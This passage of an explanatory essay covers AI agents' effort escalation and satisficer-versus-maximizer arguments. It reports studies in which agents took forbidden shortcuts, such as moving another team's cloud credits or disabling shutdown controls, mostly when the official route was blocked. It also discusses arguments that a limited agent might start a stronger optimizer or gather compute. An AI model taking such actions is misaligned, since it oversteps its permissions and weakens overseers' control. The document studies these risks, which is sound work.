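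Median token use (excluding text reused from a cache) rose from 29,400 at the lowest effort level to 91,600 at the highest for Claude Code, and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. Median program length rose from 165 lines at low effort to about 260 at the highest level for Claude Code, and from 127 to about 260 for Codex. But performance correlated only weakly with token use for Claude Code (0.28) and almost not at all for Codex (0.01).

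The study also combined performance and cost into one score, weighting them equally. The score fell as effort rose in all eight combinations of agent, task and measure, with a statistically significant drop in seven of them. This result depends on the weights, because any score that subtracts cost will fall if cost rises and performance stays the same. In one exception to the general pattern, Claude Code's more expensive runs did clearly better at predicting rare actions, with a correlation of 0.71.

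He and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not separate small gains from chance. They also told the agents to optimize a measure without saying what score would be enough, so agents that kept looking for a better model were following their instructions. The study is good evidence that extra effort often brings little benefit, but it does not test whether agents stop when they have done enough.

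### Continuing when a search is failing

Agents also use a lot of effort on tasks they never complete. In Bai and colleagues' study, all eight models solved 230 of the coding tasks and all eight failed 100. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks they all failed than on those they all solved. The increase was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi K2. On any one task, accuracy rose slightly from a model's cheapest run to its second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again.

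This might be reasonable persistence, since a hard task needs more work and an agent cannot always know that it will fail. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested that explanation by controlling when further search could help. Their agents had a budget of eight actions to search a small collection of paragraphs and answer a question. In some runs the search tool returned only irrelevant paragraphs. In others it began working after one, two or three failures, so giving up immediately would have been a mistake.

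After each search, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful. The seven agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them by itself. When the scaffold made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

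The basic instructions did not mention the eight-action limit or that unanswered questions counted as wrong. When the instructions included both, the three smallest models (7 or 8 billion parameters) began to answer, but often only on their last action. With twice the budget, they moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They also made roughly twice as many tool calls to a failing source, with no gain in accuracy.

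Another version deducted 0.05 points per call and awarded 1 point for a correct answer, so another search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least five percentage points. The three small models still did not stop searching until the deadline. A 32-billion-parameter model based its stopping partly on the evidence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. Making the scaffold stop the search after five useless results in a row worked better. It raised every model's success on failing sources, and the stopping point no longer moved when the budget doubled.

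This is the closest existing experiment to the test with idle processors. It puts a price on search and includes one condition in which more search helps and one in which it does not. However, the agents had not yet reached a sufficient result, so the experiment measures how well they abandon a hopeless search, not whether they stop after succeeding. Most of the models were also small. Claude Sonnet 5 used the evidence to some extent in deciding when to stop, without being told to.

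### Staying near a target

Another way to test whether a model stops when it has enough is to give it a target level to maintain. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) asked two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a randomly changing quantity near a target. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps and chose how much to add at each step. It received a small reward for each unit added and a much larger penalty if the level ended up more than 10 units from the target.

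Both models mostly succeeded with one target. When they had two independent quantities to control, they often behaved sensibly at first but then pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to a quantity that was already about 300 above its target, then 20, 25 and 30. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. Under the stated rules, that step earned 325 points for the units added and lost 109,840 for exceeding the target.

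A goal of maximizing reward cannot explain this, since adding nothing would have scored far better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may have been continuing the pattern of its own earlier answers. The steady increases of five fit that explanation well. They also consider a learned tendency to treat more as better, difficulty balancing two objectives, and gradual changes in the model's internal state over a long run.

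The study does not report what share of runs failed this way, and the added units were not compute that the model could use for search. It does show that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then greatly exceed it, which a short test would have missed.

### Taking resources without permission

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents take useful shortcuts that give them resources or control. The shortcuts included moving cloud credits from another team, submitting a job under an account with a larger quota, and disabling controls that would shut down a machine. Each of the seven tasks also had an official way to proceed. Ten models each ran eight versions of every task three times, which gave 168 runs per model and 1,680 in all.

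The agents used a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%:

| Version of the task | Was the shortcut allowed? | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | No | 4 of 210 |
| The agent's work is monitored | No | 6 of 210 |
| Success is critical (two versions) | No | 7 of 420 |
| The rules are vague | Unclear | 14 of 210 |
| The shortcut is useful | Yes | 17 of 210 |
| The shortcut is useless | Yes | 1 of 210 |
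| The official route is blocked | No | 37 of 210 |

Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2%) when the rules forbade it and an official route was open. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over ordinary conditions. Telling the agents that success was critical had no such effect.

The two versions that allowed the shortcut are especially relevant to effort escalation. When the shortcut was useless, agents used it in only one of 210 runs, 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was useful. Agents with a general tendency to gather resources or control should have used the permitted shortcut more often than that, even when it did not help with the task.

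The records of individual runs support this. The researchers confirmed 83 cases in which the agent took a shortcut to further its task, and in 74 of them it had tried the official route first. In one task with a blocked route, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. The tasks were short, and many of the shortcuts gave the agents control rather than compute, so the low average rate may not hold for agents that work for days and can reach many more machines.

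An agent that takes forbidden credits because its task is otherwise impossible has broken a rule, but it may not have used more than the task needs. Unauthorized resource use and effort escalation can each occur without the other.

### Agents that use too little

Agents can also leave useful resources unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A started out of service, then recovered and could process six, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still showed it as unavailable.

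In one experiment, 12 agents still had unfinished jobs when server A recovered, and none had tried it during the failure. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose server A in 1,152 decisions made with either the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules. A short description of how the server could recover made them much more likely to try it, as long as the status report clearly showed how old its information was.

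Sharing proof that server A was working created a different problem, as all five models in the study then left some capacity unused. With nine jobs left, the group could have completed eight by using both servers, but the Haiku agents that knew how recovery worked all chose server A. It completed six jobs while server B stood idle.

The agents left capacity unused because they first failed to explore and then crowded onto the same server, not because they were showing restraint. They crowded together because they had the same information and tended to make the same choice. Each agent could only decide where to send its own job, so the experiment does not measure whether it would have used more compute for itself. It does show that agents do not automatically find and use all the capacity they can reach.

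Single agents can also stop too soon. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that recent models given tasks from its own research tended to rely on their first attempts. Trying again might have been worthwhile, since none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

Users seem to complain more often about too much effort than about too little. Among the user reports of agent failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 15.4% described agents that kept running without making progress and 9.1% described wasteful use of resources, while 4.5% described agents that stopped before finishing. These figures don't show how common each problem is, because people rarely report agents that work well. An endless loop is also easier to notice than a solution the agent missed but would have found with another hour of work.

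### Why too much and too little occur together

A general tendency to use as much as possible would explain why some agents spent a doubled budget on a broken search tool, but not why others ignored a working server, relied on their first attempts or left a permitted but useless shortcut alone.

The results fit better with agents that are poor at judging when another step is worth taking. How long they continue often depends on the deadline, the effort setting or the pattern of their earlier actions. Training also affects how long they continue, as *CARE-PO* found for tool calls and as the earlier orchestrator experiments showed when a reward for low cost was removed. A larger budget can lead such agents to search much more in one task and hardly any more in another.

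The evidence suggests a different cause for taking resources. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents mostly broke clear rules when they could not finish the task otherwise, so their behaviour depended on how useful the resources were. Impossible tasks are therefore a particular risk, because no amount of extra resources will complete them and an agent that misjudges its progress may keep looking for more.

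These conclusions apply mainly to short tasks, and several of the most carefully controlled experiments used small or older models. None of the experiments tested a leading model that had days to work, already had a sufficient result and could use spare machines, and such a model could behave differently.

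## Why an agent with a limited goal might start a stronger optimizer

An agent that has already reached its target needs no more search, but one that hasn't may need a lot more, even if the target is modest. The easiest way to get that extra search may be to hand the task to a much stronger optimizer. The best-known argument for this concerns satisficers, which accept any option that reaches a threshold, and maximizers, which always take the best one.

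The idea of satisficing goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Byron explains in *Satisficing and Maximizing* that Simon thought the classic rules of rational choice require calculations no human can do. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimizer keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out. A satisficer can still have a very high threshold, such as becoming a millionaire by thirty.

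### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an agent that values paperclips and is satisfied once it expects to have nine. A 90% chance of having made ten is enough, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent then has no reason to turn the universe into paperclips or to keep recounting the ones it has.

The trouble starts if the agent can modify itself. Write U for the number of paperclips and E for the expected value. Then, in general,

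E[U | some agent is maximizing U] ≥ E[U | some agent is satisficing U]

A maximizer picks the option with the highest expected utility at every decision. An otherwise identical satisficer sometimes picks a different option, which cannot be better and may be worse. So if a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. This is easier if the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless they are very carefully programmed not to do this.

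One commenter pointed out that a satisficer unable to edit its own code could build a separate maximizer instead. Another noted that the satisficer may reach its threshold and stop while the maximizer keeps running without supervision. This problem applies especially when the maximizer is a separate system.

The inequality is nearly true by definition, but the conclusion depends on further premises, starting with the claim that a maximizer is easy to build. A general-purpose one may not be, but a narrow one often is. For example, the agent that needs a van route under 50 kilometres can write a program that stops at the first such route, or one that checks every route and keeps the shortest. Both take a few lines of code. The second program is a maximizer, though a fairly harmless one, because it only compares routes and stops when it has compared them all.

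The maximizer also has to pursue the same measure as the satisficer. If the agent can only write down an approximation of what it values, a stronger optimizer may score worse on the real measure, as happened in the experiments with best-of-N sampling on imperfect scores. A cautious satisficer might have good reason to avoid that risk.

Finally, the paperclip agent's goal gives it no reason to avoid building the maximizer, because the goal has no term for side effects, electricity or its owner's wishes. Armstrong allowed for one exception, in which other agents penalize the paperclip agent specifically for being a maximizer.

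Even with all these premises, "want" is too strong a word for many cases. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold would accept becoming a maximizer, but it would also accept staying as it is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to arguments that intelligent agents will seek power. Showing that something would help an agent achieve its goal does not show that the agent will pursue it. People, for example, often refuse to abandon their scruples even for a large gain.

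### The game show

A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer would have a positive reason to rewrite itself. Sally, who needs an expected value of at least 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, she gets 10.

Sally knows that she will accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss, her expected values are therefore:

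- as a satisficer, ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximizer, ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the maximizer reaches 9, so Sally rewrites herself before the show starts. Armstrong added the example to his post.

The example depends on its threshold of 9 being the best expected value anyone could achieve in the game. If Sally turned down the first prize with probability q, her expected value would be 8.5 + q/2, so she has to turn it down every time to reach 9. With a threshold of 8.7, turning it down 40% of the time would be enough, which would take a much milder change to her decision rule.

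One reply was that the example mixes two definitions of a satisficer. Sally might be content with an expected value of 9, or she might be maximizing a utility that stops rising at 9 paperclips. The reply is clearly right about the second definition, because the tenth paperclip is then worth nothing to her, so both strategies score 8.5 and rewriting gains her nothing.

On the first definition, the replier thought Sally would see from the start that the game is worth 9 and be content. But it is worth 9 only if she will refuse the first prize, and under her own rule she would accept it when the host offers it. Whether she needs to rewrite herself therefore depends on whether she chooses one move at a time or can commit to a whole strategy. As another commenter noted, a satisficer that can commit to a strategy could simply plan to refuse. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would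 often behave as a maximizer already. That is true in Sally's game, where only the best strategy reaches the threshold. If several strategies reached it, she could still choose among them in her usual way.

### Two meanings of "good enough"

*Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* distinguishes the same two definitions. A satisficer in the strict sense takes the first plan it finds whose expected value, E[U], reaches the threshold. An agent that maximizes E[min(U, 9)] is a maximizer whose utility is capped at 9. The two differ most on plans with a tiny chance of a vast payoff, such as the third option below, which comes from the comments on Armstrong's post.

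| Option | E[U] | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 99.9% chance of a million, otherwise none | 999,000 | 8.991 |

The strict satisficer accepts all four options, including the third, which will almost certainly leave it with nothing. The capped maximizer prefers the first and considers the third worthless. Its preferences are closer to what most people mean by being satisfied with nine paperclips.

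But real plans are never certain to work. If the best ordinary plan has a 99% chance of producing nine paperclips, the capped maximizer values it at 8.91 and prefers the enormous factory in the last row. Like the broomstick that maximizes the probability of a full cauldron, it always has a reason to make success more certain, and a stronger optimizer can help with that.

### Choosing among acceptable options

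The strict satisficer can stop at 99%, but its goal does not determine which acceptable plan it takes. By 2015, Armstrong considered this the more basic problem. *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) recalls his argument that the definition permits many pathological behaviours, and tries to add a condition that the agent should not make huge changes to the world. An agent whose goal is to find a route under 50 kilometres could meet this goal by asking a driver, writing a short program, or taking over a data centre and then writing the program.

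According to Arbital, a satisficer is *reflectively consistent* because it can approve a successor that is another satisficer, but it is not *reflectively stable* because it can approve a maximizer too. An agent can also start to optimize more strongly without completely modifying itself. At many points in its reasoning, it could as easily take the highest-ranked solution as a random good one, and each time it takes the highest-ranked one, it adds optimization that the goal did not require.

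*Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to lazy AI systems. It describes a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hands all the work to it. This can happen even if the person doesn't hate effort, as long as building the other mind is about as easy as doing the job.

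A companion page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, predicts that training an AI system not to overdo things would produce only a superficial fix that would not last as the system became much more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that companies would not try, because persistent agents are more profitable. That guess looks too strong, since compute costs money and at least one company, Moonshot AI, rewarded Kimi K2.5 for staying within a token budget. Their prediction about much more capable systems is harder to judge. It rests on their view that a simple drive to push in one direction is a more stable basis for planning than a drive to push only a little, and no experiment on current models directly tests that view.

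### Agents with an upper limit

If a minimum threshold still permits maximizing, a natural remedy is to add a ceiling. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes a *doubly bounded satisficer*, which tries to keep the expected value of U between two numbers, q and r.

For example, an agent is given two random numbers between 0 and 1 and must choose one as its payoff. Always choosing the higher number gives an average of 2/3, while choosing blindly gives 1/2. If the agent's average payoff must stay within a narrow band around 1/2, it can choose blindly but cannot maximize. If the band is around 2/3 instead, the agent must come very close to maximizing, so the effect of a limit depends on where it is set.

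*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains why a ceiling on acceptable expected utility matters. An ordinary satisficer never rejects a plan because its expected utility is too high, so if it accepts any plan, it accepts the one a maximizer would choose. With a ceiling, it can reject a plan for that reason.

The post also gives a case that no maximizer could imitate. Three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. One of them, each equally likely, is unavailable, and the agent chooses between the other two. It wants an expected value between 4 and 6. An agent that always follows one of the six possible rankings of the actions gets an average of 1.67, 3.33, 6.67 or 8.33, all outside that range. Choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0 gives exactly 5, although this is not a consistent ranking. Choosing at random also gives 5.

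A ceiling on the expected value is still a weak safeguard, because an agent can combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. For example, a paperclip agent with a permitted range of 9 to 10 might be able to start a maximizer that would make a million paperclips. If the agent starts it with a probability of 9.5 in a million and otherwise does nothing, the expected value is 9.5. Armstrong acknowledged this failure and told a commenter that the design was not really any better than a satisficer. An agent with a permitted range may also avoid information that would move its expectations out of that range.

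*Aspiration-based* agents extend this idea. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that lets a user specify a set of acceptable average results, which can cover several quantities at once. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy ten apples or oranges in total, at no more than one euro each. The algorithm works out which average results would still be achievable after each possible action, chooses an action, and sets a suitable target for the next step.

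Suppose an agent has two days and can run either a small machine that makes 3 paperclips a day or a large one that makes 10. Its target is an average total of 9 to 10 paperclips. If it runs the small machine today, it can still reach any average total from 6 to 13, so the target remains achievable, and tomorrow's target becomes 6 to 7. Tomorrow it can meet that by choosing between the machines with equal probability, which gives an average of 6.5. The guarantee covers only the average total, which is then 9.5. The actual total will be either 6 or 13.

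Dima and colleagues show that an agent whose target has no effective ceiling starts out as a kind of satisficer. As the algorithm narrows the target from step to step, the target's upper end can fall below the highest achievable value. The agent then avoids maximizing in situations where an ordinary satisficer might maximize.

Many actions usually fit the target, so the designer can add other criteria for choosing among them. One is how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, and another is how far its behaviour departs from a default policy. The researchers advise against strictly minimizing these measures, because that would bring back the problems of optimization. They suggest choosing an action at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen.

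This answers Armstrong's complaint about undefined choices more directly than a ceiling does. But the guarantee assumes an accurate model of a finite environment, and the basic algorithm doesn't rule out any available action. If one of those actions is "start an optimizer" and its average results fit the target, only the extra criteria make the algorithm less likely to choose it.

### An agent limited only by its search budget

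All of these designs limit the agent's goal. The argument that limited search keeps an agent's ambitions limited relies instead on a limit to how much the agent can compute. Armstrong's reasoning applies more strongly to an agent limited in this way than to a satisficer.

Suppose one random route in a thousand is short enough for the van's owner, and the agent can check 500 routes itself. Its chance of finding a good one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A satisficer that needs a 95% chance has to check about 3,000 routes, so it has a reason to write a search program or rent a processor, but no reason to check more than 3,000. Another agent might try to make success as likely as possible and stop at 500 routes only because it can't check more itself. That agent has a reason to go on to 10,000 routes, which gives a 99.995% chance, and then to check even more.

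This second agent never aimed to keep its search budget small. Getting another system to do more search doesn't conflict with its goal, and may take only a tool call. A satisficer might be indifferent to a stronger optimizer, but this agent benefits from one.

People usually have a reason to stop searching that an agent with a limited goal may lack. Schmidtz describes someone who limits a house search to one month because searching takes time and energy away from other goals. Settling for a good-enough house is then part of making life as a whole go well. An agent with a single task and free compute has no other goals that further searching would interfere with.

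### Priced compute and ordinary first options

A price on compute supplies part of what is missing. Schmidtz's more sophisticated optimizer stops when

P(finding something better) × value of finding it − cost of searching further < 0

If another hour of search has a 10% chance of saving the van's owner €2, that hour is worth €0.20. An agent that counts server rent as a cost will not hire a server at €1 an hour, but it will at €0.05. The cost therefore deters the agent only if it is high enough compared with what is at stake. It also has to apply to all the compute the agent could use. If the agent counts only the rent on its owner's bill, it will treat someone else's server as free.

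One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a satisficer is really an agent that maximizes paperclips minus a penalty for optimizing. Another replied that such an agent is still a maximizer. Schmidtz would agree with the reply, because a satisficer stops when an option is good enough, without calculating whether further search would be worthwhile. The label matters less to Armstrong's argument than the fact that the penalty gives the agent a reason not to build a stronger optimizer.

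The argument also loses much of its force if the agent takes the first acceptable option and ordinary options come first. Suppose a policy proposes plans one at a time. Each has a probability a of being ordinary and acceptable, and a probability b of being an acceptable plan to start a powerful optimizer. The chance that the agent ends up with the optimizer is

b / (a + b)

If 80% of proposed plans are ordinary and acceptable and one in 10,000 involves the optimizer, the chance that an accepted plan involves the optimizer is about one in 8,000. If the target is harder and only one ordinary plan in a thousand reaches it, the chance rises to one in eleven. If no ordinary plan works, the optimizer is the only acceptable option. A modest threshold therefore protects best on easy tasks. Similarly, most agents observed taking forbidden shortcuts did so when the official route was blocked.

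In a February 2026 forum discussion, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, one participant argued that current models behave like satisficers and do not become maximizers to remove their last doubts. Another replied that the models stop mainly because their abilities are limited, for example because they lose track in long contexts, and that more capable models would maximize. Neither view fits the evidence on effort very well, since some models stopped after a first attempt while others kept working without further gains.

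For an agent trained on programming, writing and running a search program is an ordinary option, and may be the first one it proposes. An agent that takes the first acceptable option would then start an optimizer much stronger than its own unaided search, without comparing it with other options.

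## Whether enlarging one's own search requires a goal of optimizing harder

An agent can start a search program without aiming to become a stronger optimizer. Suppose the van's owner gives an agent 24 addresses, and the agent writes a program that samples a million routes, then starts ten subagents to improve the best ones. It might do this for any of these reasons:

- It has a *habit*. Route problems in its training text came with long loops, or training rewarded runs in which it started subagents, so a request like this now triggers the same actions.
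- It has a *task goal*. It represents a short route as the result to bring about, and it expects more search to produce a shorter one.
- It has a *goal of optimizing harder*. It represents an increase in its own optimization strength as a result to bring about, and the delivery route is just an opportunity for it.

A task goal can also lead the agent to temporarily aim to search harder. If the agent cannot find a route under 42 kilometres, it may try to get more processors. Its goal is still a task goal, because it has no further use for the processors once it has the route. An agent with a goal of optimizing harder would have a reason to keep them for the next task, or to collect them even when it had no task.

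### Veedrac's paperclip story

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous online writer Veedrac, tells the story of a language model that seems to have no goals. Its developer has several reasons to think it is harmless. It only predicts text, each run amounts to about ten seconds of human thought, and it remembers nothing between runs. It also has no drive to gather resources, because it had no chance during training to learn that more resources would help it think.

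The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short script that does the following:

1. Ask the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, ask the model for code that carries it out.
3. Run the code.

The developer reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the developer had run it. The script might have crashed or placed a lot of orders. But one run of the model might have identified poor coordination between the runs and written code to fix it. Later runs might then have improved the program further, spread it to other machines, stored their results in a database and shut down the less organized branches.

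The original script is not an explicit search, because it tries every idea once and never compares them. It also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the model would have to write code without being told which idea to implement. In the story, the script becomes a powerful optimizer through later repairs and additions.

Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Training made the model good at answering questions, including questions unlike those in its training.
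2. For some questions, one of the best answers is a program that searches or calls a model many times.
3. A model that is good at answering can find this answer without any aim of becoming stronger.
4. Running the program can produce a much stronger optimizer than the model alone.
5. So a strong optimizer can arise without an earlier goal of optimizing harder.

Agents now routinely write search programs, so the second and fourth premises are no longer speculative. The third needs more care, because Veedrac concedes that the model considered what the program would do and how that related to the question. This is close to having the user's task as a goal for the length of one answer. The story therefore makes a good case that a goal of optimizing harder is unnecessary, but a weaker case that habit alone is enough.

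One commenter objected that the post treats agency as independent of optimization power, calling this clearly false under any reasonable definitions. To steer outcomes reliably in a changing world, a system has to notice obstacles and try something else, which is much of what people mean by agency. The story supports this objection, because the script becomes powerful only after later runs begin to handle errors and coordinate. Veedrac also accepts that the resulting structure would probably have to become an agent to be a serious threat.

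The objection does not affect the account of where the script came from, since the model that wrote it still had no aim of becoming stronger. A goal of optimizing harder appears later, in the text that runs of the model pass to one another, which includes a request for ways to improve the program. Someone who examined only the model's parameters would miss this goal.

### How outcome rewards strengthen search

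Veedrac's model learned almost entirely from text. Developers now train agents further with outcome rewards, which can strengthen the tendency to search directly.

Suppose a policy starts a search with probability π. It succeeds with probability p₁ if it searches and p₀ if it does not, and each success earns a reward of 1. Its expected reward is

J = π p₁ + (1 − π) p₀

Let π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training can adjust. The simplest methods change θ in proportion to the slope of J, which is

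dJ/dθ = π(1 − π)(p₁ − p₀)

The slope is positive whenever searching helps, and it does not depend on why the agent searches. If search raises the success rate from 60% to 61%, training makes search more likely whether the agent searched out of habit or to reach a goal.

This can also produce search on tasks that do not need it. Suppose search raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on a tenth of tasks and makes no difference on the rest. A policy that cannot distinguish the two kinds of task gains 5 points on average by searching, so it learns to search every time. If a policy can distinguish them, training still does not discourage search on the tasks where it makes no difference, because p₁ − p₀ is zero there. Subtracting 0.02 from the reward for each search would discourage it. The policy that cannot distinguish the tasks would still search every time, because searching would still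 raise its average reward by 0.03.

The factor π(1 − π) is about 250 times smaller for a policy that searches once in a thousand attempts than for one that searches half the time. Rewards therefore have little effect until the policy already does some searching. Human text contains many examples of people checking their work, backtracking and trying again.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested how much such a starting point matters, using a number puzzle called Countdown. Models that already tended to check their work and backtrack improved more under reinforcement learning. A small amount of training on these behaviours beforehand allowed models without them to improve as well.

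Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. They found changes to a base model's internal activity that made it perform particular kinds of reasoning step, then used the trained model's activity to decide when to apply each change. With changes at about 5–12% of tokens, the base models recovered roughly 76% of the performance gained through reinforcement learning. For models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, the same method recovered 11% of the gain. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models mainly when to use steps they could already perform. This fits the idea that rewards attach existing habits to new cues, but a model that judges when a step will help could give the same result.

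A small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, is the clearest example of an agent that learned to get itself more computation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the network by reinforcement learning, without any language or built-in search. Each step lowered its score by 0.1 points, and finishing a level added 10. The network often got extra computation by walking in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box. Six of these steps lower the score by 0.6 points, so, counting only the bonus for finishing, they raise the expected score if they increase the chance of solving the level by more than six percentage points.

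Taufeeque and colleagues could read the network's planned box movements from its internal activity. The plan was usually poor when a circle began, and it improved 60% faster per step during circles than at other times. When they gave the network six free steps of computation before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that such an agent refines its plan when it has to stand still.

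Training had thus taught an agent to accept a penalty in exchange for more computation, and a learned response to an unfinished plan is enough to explain this behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network compared several plans by their value but found none, though they have low confidence in this result. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, and these stood still more often. But each version was trained with its own penalties, so the experiment does not show that a network takes the penalties into account while it plays.

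Rewards depend on what an agent does, so a habit and a goal that lead to the same actions get the same reward. Which of the two training produces may depend on how varied the tasks are. Habits are quick to use and work well if the same kinds of task keep coming up, but a general goal has an advantage when tasks vary widely, because it can guide the agent where no habit applies.

### Whether a habit of searching can survive in new settings

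If an agent searched only out of habit, one might expect its searches to break down in situations that training never covered. By that reasoning, an agent that searches sensibly in an unfamiliar setting would need at least a task goal.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) created unfamiliar settings by giving 28 software tools meaningless names such as "fn_x9". Agents had to find out by trial and error what each tool did while completing five tasks in a row. With the ordinary names, 15 models completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes on average. This fell to 32% when the names were scrambled, and to 3% when some names also changed between tasks, tools sometimes failed at random and some tasks had tight deadlines.

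Completion rates varied widely between models. When only the names were scrambled, Claude Sonnet 5 and two Gemini models completed every episode, while GPT-5.4 completed 10%. When names changed between tasks, agents could have used their existing map of the tools to work out the new names, but they mostly repeated outdated guesses or tried the tools exhaustively. More reasoning effort raised the completion rate, but agents achieved this by searching more exhaustively, which used many more tokens.

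So a disposition to search can carry over to a new setting even if the agent does not adapt its search. The habit of trying every option is general enough to work with tools the agent has never seen. The objection is stronger against narrow habits. A habit of calling one subagent tool cannot explain how the agents in the July 2026 incident found an improvised message board and divided work through it, although a broader habit of cooperating might explain part of this.

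### Tenacity as a product of training

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training an AI system on hard tasks will make it tenacious as well as give it habits. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of the online material for their book, gives the example of a system with the task of curing ageing. To succeed, it would probably have to run its own experiments, choose what to learn and keep going when an approach failed. They therefore expect companies that train for such results to select for this trait, whether they mean to or not. The page cites OpenAI's o1, which showed it in a computer security contest even though OpenAI had trained the model on general puzzles rather than on hacking.

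Yudkowsky and Soares add that tenacity is useful even when the target is slightly wrong. Evolution gave people a separate desire for hot meals, rather than giving them only a desire for descendants and leaving them to work out that hot meals would help.

Someone who works tirelessly to make an axe sharper wants a better axe, so most of this argument supports a strong task goal. But the comparison with hot meals also suggests how a goal of optimizing harder could develop. If extra compute helped with nearly every training task and the agent could usually get it, training might produce a separate aim of getting compute. Veedrac's model never had the opportunity to get extra compute this way, but an orchestrator like Kimi K2.5's does, because it can start subagents on task after task. Such a goal could plausibly develop this way, but the argument gives no way to estimate how likely that is.

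Tenacity in this sense also requires giving up on methods that fail. An agent that repeats a useless search for days will not find a cure, so selecting agents for success on hard tasks should remove some of the persistence they now show.

### What each explanation predicts

Psychologists have a similar problem with rats that press a lever that delivers food, since a rat may press to get the food or simply because it sees the lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two standard tests. In contingency degradation, the experimenter starts giving food whether or not the rat presses. In devaluation, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill first. A rat that presses to get the food will press less in both cases.

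The van's owner could run similar tests. Giving the agent a broken map tool would mean that more search no longer improves the route. Telling it that any route under 50 kilometres is enough would remove the value of a shorter one. An unfamiliar resource and a price for search provide two more tests:

| Change | Habit | Task goal | Goal of optimizing harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search stops helping | Continues while the usual cue is present | Stops or changes method | Drops the useless search and looks for a more powerful one |
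| The owner declares a result sufficient | Often continues | Stops after any worthwhile checks | Continues, or gathers resources for later |
| An unfamiliar resource is available | Ignores it or treats it like a familiar one | Uses it if the task needs it | Explores and uses it even if the task does not need it |
| Search has a price | Changes little until retraining | Searches while the expected gain exceeds the price | Pays more than the task justifies, or looks for free compute |

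An agent with either kind of goal should abandon a useless search, because such a search adds nothing to optimization strength. A broken tool can therefore show whether an agent searches out of habit, but not which of the two goals it has. Declaring a result sufficient is a better way to distinguish the goals.

In animal research, *Hierarchical Action Control* calls an action goal-directed if it responds both to changes in what it causes and to changes in the value of the result, but warns that habits are harder to prove. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) show that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the experimenter has failed to make the outcome less valuable. Likewise, an agent might keep searching because it suspects that the owner would still prefer a shorter route.

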